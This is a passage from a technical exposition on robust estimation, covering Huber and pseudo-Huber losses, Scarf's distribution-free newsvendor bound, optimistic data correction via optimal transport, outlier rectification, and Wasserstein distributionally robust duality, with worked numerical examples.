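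Suppose first that the statistician distrusts the prior. If it puts every θᵢ at zero, the observations have density φ, and replacing φ by f₀ gives soft thresholding, which estimates zero when |x| ≤ k and otherwise moves x towards zero by k. An extreme observation counts as evidence of an unusual θᵢ, so the rule moves it by only k. However, f₀ may be a density that no prior could have produced. Colin Mallows proposed minimising the Fisher information only over densities that some contaminated prior can produce, which guarantees a proper Bayes rule. In an example with θ between −1 and 1 and a prior on the two endpoints, Koenker and Gu show that the Huber version has a larger error than the Bayes rule for every θ, whereas the Mallows version coincides with the Bayes rule. For a prior on −2 and 2 with no limits on θ, the expected squared error is at most about 1.67 for both versions when ε =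 0.2, but unbounded for the original Bayes rule. If the prior is right, this protection raises the average error from 0.27 to 0.41 for Mallows and 0.48 for Huber.

Doubting that the noise is normal has the opposite effect on extreme observations. Here f₀ replaces the normal density of the noise, so the rule treats an extreme xᵢ as more likely to be a bad measurement and shrinks it more. Koenker and Gu simulated 500 means, about 90% of them 0 and the rest 3. When a fifth of the noise had three times the usual standard deviation, the method that assumes normal noise had a mean squared error of 0.96, and the Huber version with ε = 0.1 had 0.69. When all the noise was normal, the first method had an error of 0.35 and the Huber version had 0.43.

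## Only the mean and variance are known: a smooth Huber-shaped loss

Huber's adversary had to leave most of the distribution normal. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, from *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), the adversary may choose any distribution with mean μ and variance σ². These distributions form a moment ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions defined by fixed averages.

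The newsvendor buys q copies at cost c each, sells what it can at price p and cannot return the rest. Demand X is uncertain. Each unit of unmet demand forgoes a profit of p − c, and each unsold copy loses c. With τ = 1 − c/p, the total loss is p times the pinball loss of X − q. The order is therefore a forecast of demand, and the best order for a known distribution is its τ-quantile. Scarf looked for the order with the highest guaranteed expected profit. That order also has the smallest worst-case pinball loss, because all the permitted distributions have the same mean. The easiest case to solve is when the price is twice the cost, so that τ is 0.5 and the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

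### The cheapest parabola above the absolute error

For a fixed forecast q, the adversary chooses the distribution with mean μ and variance σ² that maximizes E|X − q|. These constraints fix the averages of X and X², so the dual functions are quadratics, and the dual objective is the quadratic's average.

To find quadratics that lie above the absolute error, take any d > 0 and start from (|x − q| − d)² ≥ 0. Expanding the square and dividing by 2d gives

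|x − q| ≤ ((x − q)² + d²)/(2d).

The right side is a parabola that touches the absolute error at q − d and q + d and lies above it everywhere else. The average of (X − q)² is σ² + (μ − q)², so the parabola costs (σ² + (μ − q)² + d²)/(2d). A small d makes it too steep and a large d makes it too high in the middle. The cost is lowest at d = √(σ² + (μ − q)²), where it equals d itself. Therefore

E|X − q| ≤ √(σ² + (μ − q)²).

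A distribution that reaches this bound can have mass only at the two points where the parabola touches the absolute error. For the mean to be μ, the upper point q + d must have probability ½(1 + (μ − q)/d), and the lower point q − d must have the remaining probability. The variance is then σ², as required. Every outcome lies at distance d from the forecast, so the expected absolute error is d. The parabola and the two-point distribution are therefore both optimal, and there is no duality gap.

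Kuhn and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove Scarf's bound in its usual form, which concerns unmet demand:

E[max(X − q, 0)] ≤ ½(√(σ² + (μ − q)²) + μ − q).

The two bounds are equivalent because max(s, 0) is half of |s| + s, and the mean of s = X − q is fixed. Gallego and Moon (1993), in *The distribution free newsboy problem*, gave a very short proof of the ordering rule that follows.

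With s = μ − q, the worst-case absolute error is √(σ² + s²). Subtracting the constant σ gives the pseudo-Huber loss with threshold σ, which *Algorithmic Theory of ODEs and Sampling from Well-conditioned Logconcave Densities* (2018) describes as a smooth alternative to the Huber loss. This loss is close to s²/(2σ) when |s| is small compared with σ, and to |s| − σ when |s| is large compared with σ. Taking the worst case therefore smooths the corner of the absolute error over a width of about σ.

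The slope of the pseudo-Huber loss is s/√(σ² + s²), which is also the probability of the upper point minus the probability of the lower one. It therefore stays between −1 and 1. As a maximum over slopes, the worst-case error is

√(σ² + s²) = max over |u| ≤ 1 of (us + σ√(1 − u²)).

This formula has a square root where the Huber loss has a quadratic term in u, so its slope approaches its limit without reaching it. At s = σ its slope is 0.71, while that of a Huber loss with the same threshold and outer slope is already 1.

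### Unequal costs and the sample

The pinball loss of a residual s is ½|s| + (τ − ½)s. The average of the linear term is (τ − ½)(μ − q) under every permitted distribution, so the adversary can raise only the average of the first term. The two-point distribution found above is therefore the worst case for every τ, and the worst-case pinball loss is

½√(σ² + (μ − q)²) + (τ − ½)(μ − q).

Setting its derivative in q to zero gives the robust forecast

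q = μ + σ(2τ − 1)/(2√(τ(1 − τ))),

with a worst-case loss of σ√(τ(1 − τ)).

The five observations 0, 1, 2, 4 and 18 have mean 5 and variance 44, so σ is about 6.63. At τ = 0.8 the robust forecast lies 0.75σ above the mean, at about 9.97. The worst-case distribution puts probability 0.8 on 1.68 and 0.2 on 18.27, which gives an expected loss of 2.65. The average pinball loss on the sample is 2.6 for every q from 4 to 18, so all of these forecasts fit the sample equally well. Their worst-case losses differ, rising from 2.65 at the robust forecast to 3.65 at q = 4 and 3.40 at q = 18.

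Kuhn and colleagues point out that the worst-case distribution changes with the decision. The game still has a least favourable distribution, which is the adversary's reply to the robust forecast. It puts probability τ on the lower point and 1 − τ on the upper one. Under it, every forecast between the two points has the same expected loss, σ√(τ(1 − τ)), and every forecast outside them has a higher one, so the robust forecast is also optimal for this distribution. This two-point distribution is very different from Huber's least favourable density, which is normal in the middle with exponential tails.

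In *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) show that the orders from Scarf's model are also optimal for a much more ordinary distribution than its two-valued worst case. This answers critics who object that real demand never takes just two values, so the model may guard against the wrong thing. Das, Dhara and Natarajan argue that the order is what matters in practice. Let T follow a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, centred at μ with scale σ/√2. Then E|T − q| equals √(σ² + (μ − q)²) for every q, so the robust forecast at any level τ is the τ-quantile of T. T has infinite variance, so it is not in the ambiguity set.

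The heavy tails of T explain how the forecasts behave at high levels.

| Level τ | Robust forecast, in σ above the mean | Normal quantile, in σ above the mean | Robust forecast for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 9.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 13.84 |
| 0.95 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 18.70 |
| 0.99 | 4.92 | 2.33 | 37.67 |

Scarf had already noticed that the robust order is close to the best order for a normal approximation to Poisson demand when τ is between 0.05 and 0.95. Beyond that range, the robust order is much larger.

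### When demand cannot be negative

Scarf's original model also requires demand to be non-negative, which can change the answer a great deal. The lower point q − d is negative whenever q is below (σ² + μ²)/(2μ), which is 6.9 for the sample. As Das and colleagues set out, the adversary's best choice for all such forecasts is the same distribution, with mass at zero and at (σ² + μ²)/μ. With the sample's mean and variance, it puts probability 0.64 on 0 and 0.36 on 13.8. The worst-case loss is then linear in q, and the newsvendor should order nothing if τ is below σ²/(σ² + μ²), which is 0.64 here.

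So the robust forecast at τ = 0.5 falls from 5 to 0. If X is never negative and has mean 5, a forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of exactly 5 whatever the distribution, while a forecast of 5 can have an expected absolute error of 6.38. The forecast of 9.97 at τ = 0.8 does not change, because its lower point, 1.68, is positive.

The newsvendor does not need to know the moments exactly. The worst-case loss increases with σ, so an upper bound on the variance gives the same order quantity as a known variance equal to that bound. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) proves that, with this variance bound, Scarf's rule remains optimal even when the mean is known only to lie in an interval.

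### Whether more moments would help

Das and colleagues replace the variance with the average of X^α for some α > 1, so the dual function is a combination of 1, x and x^α. The best such function generally has no closed formula, but the robust order is still a quantile of one fixed distribution, whose tail falls off roughly like a power law with index α. The choice of α matters most at extreme levels. For lognormal demand with mean and standard deviation 50, the best order at τ = 0.99998 is about 1,080, while Scarf's formula gives 5,640. Fixing the mean and the fifth moment lowers the robust order to about 1,390, but fixing the eighth moment instead of the fifth gives 1,913.

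Moments may not determine a quantile, however many are known. A variable that is 0 with probability ¼ and 2 with probability ¾ has the same mean and variance as one that is 1 with probability ¾ and 3 with probability ¼, but their medians are 2 and 1. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, extend this construction to infinitely many values that spread out rapidly. For any level τ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and any whole number B of at least 3, they build two distributions that agree on every moment but have τ-quantiles of 1 and B. They also show that any order based on moments, even a randomised one, can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the profit available to someone who knows the distribution.

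This does not contradict Scarf's guarantee, which limits the loss in absolute terms. The distributions that Cristi and colleagues use have a standard deviation much larger than either quantile, so the bound σ√(τ(1 − τ)) still holds but is very weak.

The dual argument also requires an objective that is linear in the distribution. The objective is not linear when a planner gives extra weight to certain quantiles of demand, such as the middle band that a capacity contract covers. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions*, therefore optimise over the quantile function directly. For an expected convex loss, their condition makes the worst-case quantile function a shifted and rescaled copy of the slope of the loss. Absolute error has slope −1 below the forecast and 1 above it, so the worst-case quantile function takes two values. This recovers the two-point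 distribution without using a parabola.

### A separate distribution for each label

So far the pseudo-Huber loss has been a function of μ − q, the gap between one mean and one forecast. To turn it into a loss on the residuals of individual observations, treat each recorded label yᵢ as the mean of its own unknown distribution with variance σ². This might suit a recorded temperature that stands for a whole district, where the value at any particular spot differs from the record but the record is right on average. If the adversary chooses each distribution separately, the total worst-case absolute error of a common forecast θ is

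√(σ² + (y₁ − θ)²) + … + √(σ² + (yₙ − θ)²).

If we replace θ with a prediction that depends on the inputs, we get pseudo-Huber regression, with σ as the threshold. Doing the same with the pinball loss gives a smooth version of quantile regression, in which each observation's pull stays between τ − 1 and τ.

For the sample with σ = 3, the minimiser is 2.69, and the slipped decimal point moves it only to 2.71. The Huber estimate with δ = 3 is 2.5 in both cases. The minimiser moves slightly because the slope is 0.98 at the original value and can still increase a little.

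This resistance to outliers comes from the absolute error, not from the adversary. When σ = 0, there is no adversary and the estimate is the median, which the slipped decimal point does not change. As σ grows, the estimate moves towards the mean, and at σ = 13 the slip raises it from 4.20 to 5.16. Guarding against more variation around each label therefore gives less protection against a false label. The worst-case guarantee does not cover the false label either, because it assumes that every recorded value is the correct mean.

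### Outliers in the estimated mean and variance

The protection disappears if the statistician goes back to a single ambiguity set and estimates μ and σ from contaminated data. For absolute error, √(σ² + (μ − q)²) is smallest at q = μ, whatever σ is, so the best forecast is the sample mean, which rises from 5 to 361.4 after the slip. The limit on the slope doesn't prevent this because it applies to the gap between μ and q, and the false value moves μ itself. The damage is greater at τ = 0.8, where the robust forecast also depends on σ. The false value inflates σ to 719, and the forecast rises from 9.97 to about 901.

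The same thing happens in regression. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) considers an adversary who must match the data's input distribution and its average products of inputs and labels. For squared error, the minimax prediction rule is ordinary least squares. A false label changes those average products and therefore the fitted line, just as it does without an adversary.

A moment ambiguity set does offer protection after the fit, provided the moments are right. Das and colleagues test this with exponential, lognormal and Pareto demand, taking the moments from the clean distribution and then mixing in a share of heavy-tailed demand. At high service levels, a small share is enough for the robust order to beat the order that was optimal for clean demand. However, the test favours the robust order, because the demand they mix in follows the distribution for which that order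 is optimal. If the records themselves are contaminated, the statistician could replace the sample mean and variance with estimates that resist outliers, such as Huber's for the centre, but the protection would then come from those estimates and depend on their quality.

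## Squared loss after the most favourable correction of the data

In the optimistic, min-min approach to contaminated data, the statistician chooses the corrections along with θ. Unpenalized corrections would make every fit perfect, so the objective must include a penalty for them. If the loss is half the squared residual and the penalty is δ per unit of distance that an observation is moved, the resulting estimate is exactly Huber's.

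### The cheapest correction

Suppose the recorded value is y and the statistician replaces it with y′. The corrected value incurs squared loss, and the correction itself costs δ|y − y′|. With the best choice of y′, the total is

min over y′ of ½(y′ − θ)² + δ|y − y′| = h_δ(y − θ).

To check this, suppose we gradually move an observation y > θ, with residual s = y − θ, down towards θ. This reduces the loss at a rate equal to the current residual and adds a penalty of δ per unit moved. Moving y therefore lowers the total until the residual falls to δ, at y = θ + δ. If s is at most δ, the observation stays where it is and the loss is s²/2. Otherwise it moves by s − δ, which adds a penalty of δ(s − δ), and the remaining residual of δ adds a loss of δ²/2. The total is δs − δ²/2, the linear part of the Huber loss. The same argument applies to values below θ.

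This operation is an infimal convolution. It splits s into two parts, applies a different function to each and minimises the sum over all splits. The conjugate of an infimal convolution is the sum of the two functions' conjugates. Here, the conjugate of the squared loss is u²/2, and the conjugate of the correction penalty is zero when |u| ≤ δ and infinite otherwise. The sum of these conjugates is the conjugate of the Huber loss, so the limit on the slope of the Huber loss and the penalty per unit of correction both equal δ.

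With δ = 2, the sample 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 gives the estimate 7/3.

| Recorded value | Corrected value | Distance moved | Remaining residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −4/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5/3 |
| 18 | 13/3 | 41/3 | 2 |

The estimate is the mean of the corrected values. If the 18 becomes 1,800, the best correction still takes it to 13/3, so the estimate stays the same and only the penalty for moving it rises. The correction leaves the suspect observation at the edge of the permitted band, where it still pulls on the estimate with strength 2, and is not meant to recover the true value. It also moves the 0, which may be correct.

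The same identity holds for distributions. Let P̂ be the empirical distribution and W₁ the type-1 Wasserstein distance. Then the minimum over Q of E_Q[½(Y − θ)²] + δW₁(Q, P̂) is the average Huber loss, because a transport plan can move each observation independently to the point that minimises its squared loss plus δ times the distance moved. Huber regression is therefore least squares with best-case transport. By contrast, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) lets an adversary move the mass to raise the loss.

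The statistician could also work with a fixed budget instead of a fixed price. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, prove a strong duality theorem for this version. For squared loss and a type-1 ball of radius r, their theorem makes the best-case risk equal to

max over λ ≥ 0 of [average of h_λ(yᵢ − θ) − λr].

The Huber threshold is now the penalty λ per unit of distance at which the statistician's corrections use exactly the budget. The corrections in the table cover a total distance of 14, or 2.8 per observation, so a budget of r = 2.8 gives the same estimate as λ = 2. Replacing the 18 with a second 4 would also fit within this budget, but the total remaining loss would be slightly higher, at 6.4 instead of 6.33.

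The two versions correct the slipped decimal point by very different amounts. With a fixed penalty of 2 per unit moved, the statistician moves the 1,800 to 13/3. A fixed budget of 2.8 per observation moves it only to 1,786, and the estimate becomes 358.6. The Huber loss's resistance to outliers therefore depends on letting the total correction grow with the error.

Penalising upward and downward moves at different rates gives the quantile losses. Suppose the penalty per unit is τ for moving an observation down and 1 − τ for moving it up, and the squared residual has weight 1/(2κ). The smallest possible sum of the movement penalty and the weighted squared residual is then exactly the quantile Huber loss. As κ goes to zero, the weight on the residual grows without bound, so every observation moves to θ and the sum becomes the pinball loss. The τ-quantile is thus the point to which all the data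 can be moved with the smallest total penalty, and the median is the case of equal penalties.

### One shift for each observation

In regression, write γᵢ = yᵢ − y′ᵢ for the correction to label i, xᵢ for its inputs and β for the coefficients. Huber regression minimises, over β and all the γᵢ,

the sum of ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − γᵢ)² + δ|γᵢ|.

This is ordinary least squares with one extra coefficient per observation and a penalty on the absolute size of the extra coefficients. The lasso, a standard method for regression with many inputs, uses the same penalty because it sets many coefficients exactly to zero. Any program that solves the lasso can therefore compute a Huber fit with a lasso penalty on β if the inputs include an extra column for each observation, as *Out-of-sample error estimate for robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2020) notes.

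The observations with nonzero shifts are those whose residuals lie on the linear part of the loss. In the sample, these are the value 0, with a shift of −1/3, and the value 18, with a shift of 41/3. A nonzero shift is therefore weak evidence that a value is false, and the size of the shift is more informative.

### Favourable weights and fixed fees

Corrections can also change the weights of the observations instead of their values. In *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, Jiang and Xie study the general problem of minimising expected loss over both the decision and the distribution. In one example, the statistician chooses the weights of N squared residuals, each at most 1/k. The best choice puts weight 1/k on the k smallest squared residuals and zero on the rest. This is least trimmed squares, a classical robust method. With k = 4, it matches the earlier optimistic deletion of the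 18 and gives 1.75.

Other sets of distributions produce other estimators. If each squared residual may be replaced by the k-th smallest one, the result is Winsorized regression, which lowers extreme squared residuals to that value. If it may be replaced by a constant H, the result is the Huber-skip estimator, with loss min(s², H). In terms of corrections, H is a fixed penalty for replacing an observation with its prediction, however far apart they are. An observation whose residual exceeds √H in size has no influence on the fit. Jiang and Xie also obtain the median, quantile regression, the Huber estimator and Tukey's bisquare estimator from favourable distributions.

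Their main interest is planning problems, where a decision can be ruinously expensive or impossible in a few scenarios. A worst-case method concentrates on those scenarios, while a favourable one can reduce their weight. Reducing their weight also turns a constraint that must hold in every scenario into one that may fail with probability ε.

Favourable problems, like other min-min problems, are usually not convex. *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) identifies this as the main difficulty. Huber regression is still convex because ½(y′ − θ)² + δ|y − y′| is jointly convex in θ and y′, and minimising a jointly convex function over y′ leaves a convex function of θ.

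The Huber-skip estimator has no such protection. For the sample with H = 16, its total loss has its minimum, 24.75, at θ = 1.75. But an algorithm that starts near the outlier stays there, because θ = 18 is also a local minimum, with a total loss of 64. All the other observations are more than 4 away from it, so small changes in θ do not affect their losses.

### Moving a few observations a long way

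Blanchet and colleagues look for a compromise between Huber's penalty, which is proportional to the distance moved, and a fixed penalty per move. Their penalty for moving an observation from y to y′ is |y − y′|^r with r between 0 and 1, and they use r = ½ in most of their experiments. With r = ½, one move of 16 units has a penalty of 4, while two moves of 8 units have a total penalty of about 5.7. The correction with the smallest total penalty therefore moves a few observations a long way and leaves the others in place.

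They combine this penalty with absolute loss. Moving an observation with residual s a distance m towards the fit gives a total of |s| − m + λm^r. This is concave in m, so the total is smallest when the observation either stays where it is or moves all the way to the fitted value. The resulting loss is the smaller of |s| and λ|s|^r. With r = ½, moving the observation gives the smaller loss once |s| exceeds λ². Beyond that point the slope is λ/(2√|s|), so an outlier's influence decreases with distance, whereas under the Huber loss it stays at δ.

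The fitting procedure works with a fixed budget. At each step it sorts the observations by absolute residual, moves those with the largest residuals to their fitted values until the budget runs out, and adjusts the model to the remaining observations. One can choose the budget by cross-validation.

In one simulation, the clean values were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the false values were normal with mean 25 and the same standard deviation. Blanchet and colleagues measured the average absolute error on the clean values over 100 trials. Even a perfect estimate of the centre would have an error of about 1.60.

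| Share of false values | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.01 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 10.01 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 1.96 |
| 49% | 12.26 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 2.90 |

The trimmed mean had the advantage of being set with the true share of false values. Rectification used a budget of 0.5 per observation throughout and moved about 10% of the observations at every level of contamination. This is expected, since a move of 25 units uses 5 units of budget, which is the total for ten observations. With 45% false values, moving all of them would take a budget of about 2.25 per observation, and the error was lowest at a budget near 2.

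The concave penalty on moving observations is essential to these results. When the same experiments used a squared penalty, all the observations moved towards each other and the estimates were poor. The explanation is simple for estimating a centre. Swapping the loss and the penalty doesn't change their infimal convolution, so absolute loss with a squared penalty gives the Huber loss again, up to a constant factor. The concave penalty goes beyond Huber's method but makes the problem non-convex.

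A second test used real data on stock options. An option's price implies a forecast of how volatile the stock will be, and traders fit a smooth surface to these implied volatilities across strike prices and expiry dates. A financial data firm selected nearly 2,000 sets of US stock options from 2019 to 2021 that contained significant outliers. On held-out options, the mean absolute percentage error averaged 0.294 for ordinary kernel smoothing, 0.236 for smoothing after a standard outlier filter, and 0.225 for rectification with a fixed budget.

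Most of the gain over the filter came from the hardest cases. The median errors were almost equal, at 0.172 and 0.170, but the 95th percentile fell from 0.602 to 0.535. The held-out options came from the same contaminated sets, so part of the remaining error comes from outliers that a good surface should not fit. When each surface was used to predict the next trading day, the average error was 0.203, against 0.216 for the filter.

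They also trained neural networks on German stock index options after multiplying a share of the prices by ten. Rectification lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.077 to 0.075 when 20% of the prices were corrupted, and from 0.168 to 0.141 when 40% were. For neural networks, the procedure is a heuristic and lacks the guarantees it has in the linear case.

### Optimism is not a guarantee

A small worst-case risk guarantees a small expected loss under every distribution in the set. The best-case risk is only a lower bound on those losses, so it can be far smaller than the loss under the clean distribution, even if the set contains that distribution.

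With a large budget, the bound is useless for choosing among a wide range of estimates. If the sample may move by an average of 5 units per observation, every estimate θ from 0 to about 4.67 has a best-case loss of zero, because the budget is enough to move all five observations to θ.

Blanchet and colleagues justify optimism on the grounds that the data are contaminated before the model is fitted, but that order alone does not make the most favourable correction the best response.

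For the transport cost that gives Huber's estimate, the 1964 game fills part of the gap, because the same estimate has the smallest worst-case variance there. That guarantee holds however the estimate is derived, but it does not extend to rectification with a concave transport cost. For that method, Blanchet and colleagues prove what the corrected distribution looks like and how to compute it, but their evidence for the method's accuracy is experimental.

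Jiang and Xie propose adding some pessimism back by taking the worst case of a favourable risk over an outer set of distributions around the data. The error of this combination shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. They warn that the outliers regain their influence if the outer set is too large.

### False labels in finite samples

Huber's theorem concerns large samples and symmetric contamination. A simple argument suggests how large the error is when an adversary corrupts o of n labels arbitrarily. When estimating a centre, each bad label pulls the estimate with strength at most δ, so together they pull with strength at most oδ. If the estimate moves a small distance, each good observation inside the threshold pulls back with strength equal to that distance. The error from the outliers should therefore be about δo/n when o is small compared with n.

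Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ₁-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, prove a result of this form for regression. They assume normally distributed inputs, normal noise with standard deviation σ, and p coefficients of which at most s are nonzero. The estimator adds a lasso penalty on the coefficients to the Huber loss. If s and o are small enough relative to n, then with high probability its error is at most a constant times

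σ × [√(s log p / n) + o log n / n].

The first term is the usual error of sparse regression on clean data, and the second is the effect of the false labels. No method can improve on the rate √(s log(p/s)/n) + o/n, so Huber regression is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the 1964 theorem, this result covers asymmetric contamination, including false labels that all err in the same direction.

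Earlier analyses of the same estimator had √(o/n) in place of o/n. With 1% false labels, this is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Those proofs bounded the errors in the coefficients and in the shifts γᵢ together. The noise in a false label limits how precisely its shift can be recovered, and the errors in the shifts add up to √(o/n). Dalalyan and Thompson observe that errors in the shifts affect the coefficients only through the products of these errors with the inputs, which largely cancel when the inputs are normally distributed. At the opposite extreme, where each input column is nonzero for only one observation, a shift cannot be distinguished from a coefficient, and the method fails.

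They also ran 200 repetitions of a simulation with 1,000 observations, 100 inputs and up to 25% false labels. The root-mean-square error grew linearly with the share of false labels, as the theorem predicts.

The theorem is less useful for choosing δ. With 1,000 observations and a guarantee that holds with probability 96%, its threshold is about 9.6σ, whereas the 1964 game gives 1.40σ for 5% contamination. The larger threshold ensures that the fit leaves almost every clean label unchanged, which simplifies the proof. Dalalyan and Thompson describe some of the constants as too large to be relevant in practice.

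### When most labels are false

No method can tolerate a majority of false labels if the adversary sees the data first, because the false labels could follow a regression line of their own. This limit does not apply if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes the errors without knowing the inputs.

With a single normal input of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a false label pulls on the coefficient with strength δ times the size of its input, in a direction that depends on the signs of the input and the error. An adversary who sees the inputs can make all the pulls point the same way. An oblivious adversary doesn't see them, so its pulls have random signs and mostly cancel. With δ = 1 and 6,000 false labels out of 10,000, the total pull is typically about √6,000, or 77. If the other 4,000 labels are exact, they balance this pull at a coefficient error of only about 0.02.

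In *Consistent Regression When Oblivious Outliers Overwhelm* (2021), d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer prove the general result. If a share α of the labels has bounded noise and the inputs are normal, Huber regression with d coefficients has an error of order √(d/(α²n)). This error goes to zero as n grows, even when α is well below one half, and no method can achieve a better rate in general. By contrast, if an adversary sees the data, the error includes a term o/n, which does not shrink when the share of false data stays constant.

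The cancellation depends on inputs that take both signs. An intercept has the constant input 1, so false labels that are all too high all pull it in the same direction. Their effects on the intercept cancel only if the label errors themselves balance around zero.

### One extreme input

All these results assume correct inputs. A single false observation with an extreme input can ruin a Huber fit. For example, suppose four exact observations have inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels equal to the inputs, so the true line through the origin has slope 1. A fifth, false observation has input 20 and label −20.

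| Method | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.86 |
| Huber regression, δ = 2 | −0.95 |
| Absolute loss | −1 |

Each observation pulls on the slope with its input times its capped residual, so the four good observations together pull with at most 2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 20. The false observation has an input of 20, so a residual of 1 is enough to balance them. The fitted line must therefore pass within 1 unit of the false point, and the cap never limits that point's pull. It does limit the pull of three of the four good observations, which is why Huber regression does worse here than least squares.

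The most favourable correction is also wrong in this example. Keeping the true slope and correcting the false label has a total cost of 78, compared with 31.5 for keeping the false label and moving the good labels towards its line. An adversary can produce any slope by moving the false point farther out and choosing its label to match, so the breakdown point of Huber regression is only 1/n when the inputs can be false.

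Less extreme inputs can also cause trouble if there are many of them. In a regression experiment by Blanchet and colleagues, the clean inputs had mean 0 and followed the line y = 0.1 − 0.8x. The false inputs had mean 4 and followed a parallel line 10 units higher. With 45% false observations, the average loss on clean data was 1.80 for least squares, 1.87 for Huber regression and 1.90 for absolute loss. Huber regression was slightly worse than least squares at all five contamination levels tested, from 20% to 49%.

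Rectification, which can move inputs as well as labels, had an average loss of 0.80. The loss varied widely between trials, with two standard deviations equal to 0.60. Each fit was the best of ten random starts.

A partial remedy is to discard observations with extreme inputs before fitting. Dalalyan and Thompson sketch an argument that the effect of the outliers is then of order o^(3/2)/n instead of o/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 false observations out of 10,000, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01. They note that methods designed for corrupted inputs have better rates, but the Huber estimator can be used without knowing the covariance of the inputs or the number of nonzero coefficients.

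### Averaging whole distributions

In some data sets each observation is a distribution, such as the times of day at which passengers use a station. A barycentre is an average of such observations, defined as the distribution with the smallest average transport cost to them. If the cost is squared distance, the barycentre behaves like a mean and a few unusual distributions can distort it, whereas it behaves like a median if the cost is distance.

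Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz (2026), in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, use the Huber loss of the distance as the transport cost. The identity for single observations also applies here. The Huber cost between a candidate ν and an observed distribution μ equals

min over ρ of ½W₂(ν, ρ)² + δW₁(ρ, μ),

where W₂ is the type-2 Wasserstein distance. The statistician corrects μ to ρ at a price of δ per unit, and then pays half the squared distance from ν to the corrected version.

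The dual problem is again to choose functions, here f and g, that maximise the average of f under ν plus the average of g under μ, subject to f(x) + g(y) ≤ h_δ(|x − y|) for all x and y. The optimal functions have slopes of at most δ, just as single observations have limited influence. A candidate ν is a barycentre exactly when we can choose an optimal f for each observed distribution so that the average of these functions is zero wherever ν has mass and nonnegative elsewhere.

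For distributions on a line, each quantile of the barycentre is the ordinary Huber estimate computed from the observed distributions' quantiles at the same level. If the five observations are point masses at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 18 and δ = 2, the barycentre is a point mass at 7/3. The barycentre approaches the median-like version as δ goes to zero and the mean-like version as δ goes to infinity. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz prove that the problem stays convex and that moving the barycentre arbitrarily far requires replacing about half the observed distributions.

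An alternative is to apply the Huber loss to the overall Wasserstein distance, which gives each observed distribution a single weight. The two methods agree when the distributions differ only by a shift, but not when only part of a distribution is wrong. In one of the paper's models, the lower half of every distribution is informative, but in a share ε of them the upper half has moved far away. The single weight then discards the informative half along with the bad one, so with ε = 20% this method needs 25% more observations to estimate the lower half as well as the other method does. However, a single weight may be better when a whole distribution is wrong.

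The experiments show a modest benefit. One test used London Underground data from 12 stations with a morning peak and 5 with an evening peak, and the aim was to recover a typical morning profile. The average Wasserstein distance to new morning stations was 0.0526 for the mean-like barycentre, 0.0522 for the median-like one and 0.0518 for the Huber version. However, δ was chosen using separate morning stations known to be clean, which a statistician with only contaminated records wouldn't have.

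## Huber and quantile regression when probability mass may be moved a limited average distance

In the optimistic approach, the statistician moves observations towards the fit. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues instead let an adversary move them to raise the loss after the statistician has chosen a model. The adversary may choose any distribution within type-1 Wasserstein distance r of the sample. For the sample 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 and r = 1, the adversary can move one whole observation by 5 units, or all five by 1 unit each.

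For the Huber and pinball losses, the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus a penalty on the regression coefficients. The formula follows from a dual problem with a single multiplier.

### From transport plans to one multiplier

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the observations, ℓ(z) the loss of a fixed model at z, and d(z, z′) the distance between z and z′. The adversary moves the mass by a transport plan, or coupling, which is a joint distribution of starting points and end points. All the mass starts at the n observations, so the plan consists of n distributions Q₁, …, Qₙ, where Qᵢ describes where the mass at zᵢ goes. The adversary maximises the average of E_{Qᵢ}[ℓ(Z)] over i, subject to the average of E_{Qᵢ}[d(Z, zᵢ)] over i being at most r.

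Now replace the limit on distance with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of distance, and give the adversary a credit of λr. The payoff becomes

λr + average over i of E_{Qᵢ}[ℓ(Z) − λd(Z, zᵢ)].

If a plan stays within the budget, the credit is at least as large as the charge, so this payoff is at least the expected loss. Therefore, for every λ, the maximum payoff over all plans, including those that exceed the budget, is an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

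Without a shared budget, the adversary can treat each observation separately. An expectation cannot exceed the largest value of the quantity inside it, and the adversary gets as close to that value as it likes by sending all the mass of zᵢ to one point. The supremum over distributions thus becomes a supremum over points. Define the potential function

φ_λ(z) = sup over z′ of [ℓ(z′) − λd(z, z′)].

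The dual problem is to minimise λr plus the average of φ_λ(zᵢ) over λ ≥ 0.

This is the search for the function above the loss that gives the smallest bound on the worst-case average, with G now the class of functions that are Lipschitz with constant λ, meaning that their values at any two points differ by at most λ times the distance between them. Moving the mass an average distance of r raises the average of such a function by at most λr. The potential function φ_λ is the lowest function in G that lies above the loss. It lies above the loss because its definition allows z′ = z. It is the lowest because any other candidate g satisfies g(z) ≥ g(z′) − λd(z, z′) ≥ ℓ(z′) − λd(z, z′) for every z′, and therefore g(z) ≥ φ_λ(z).

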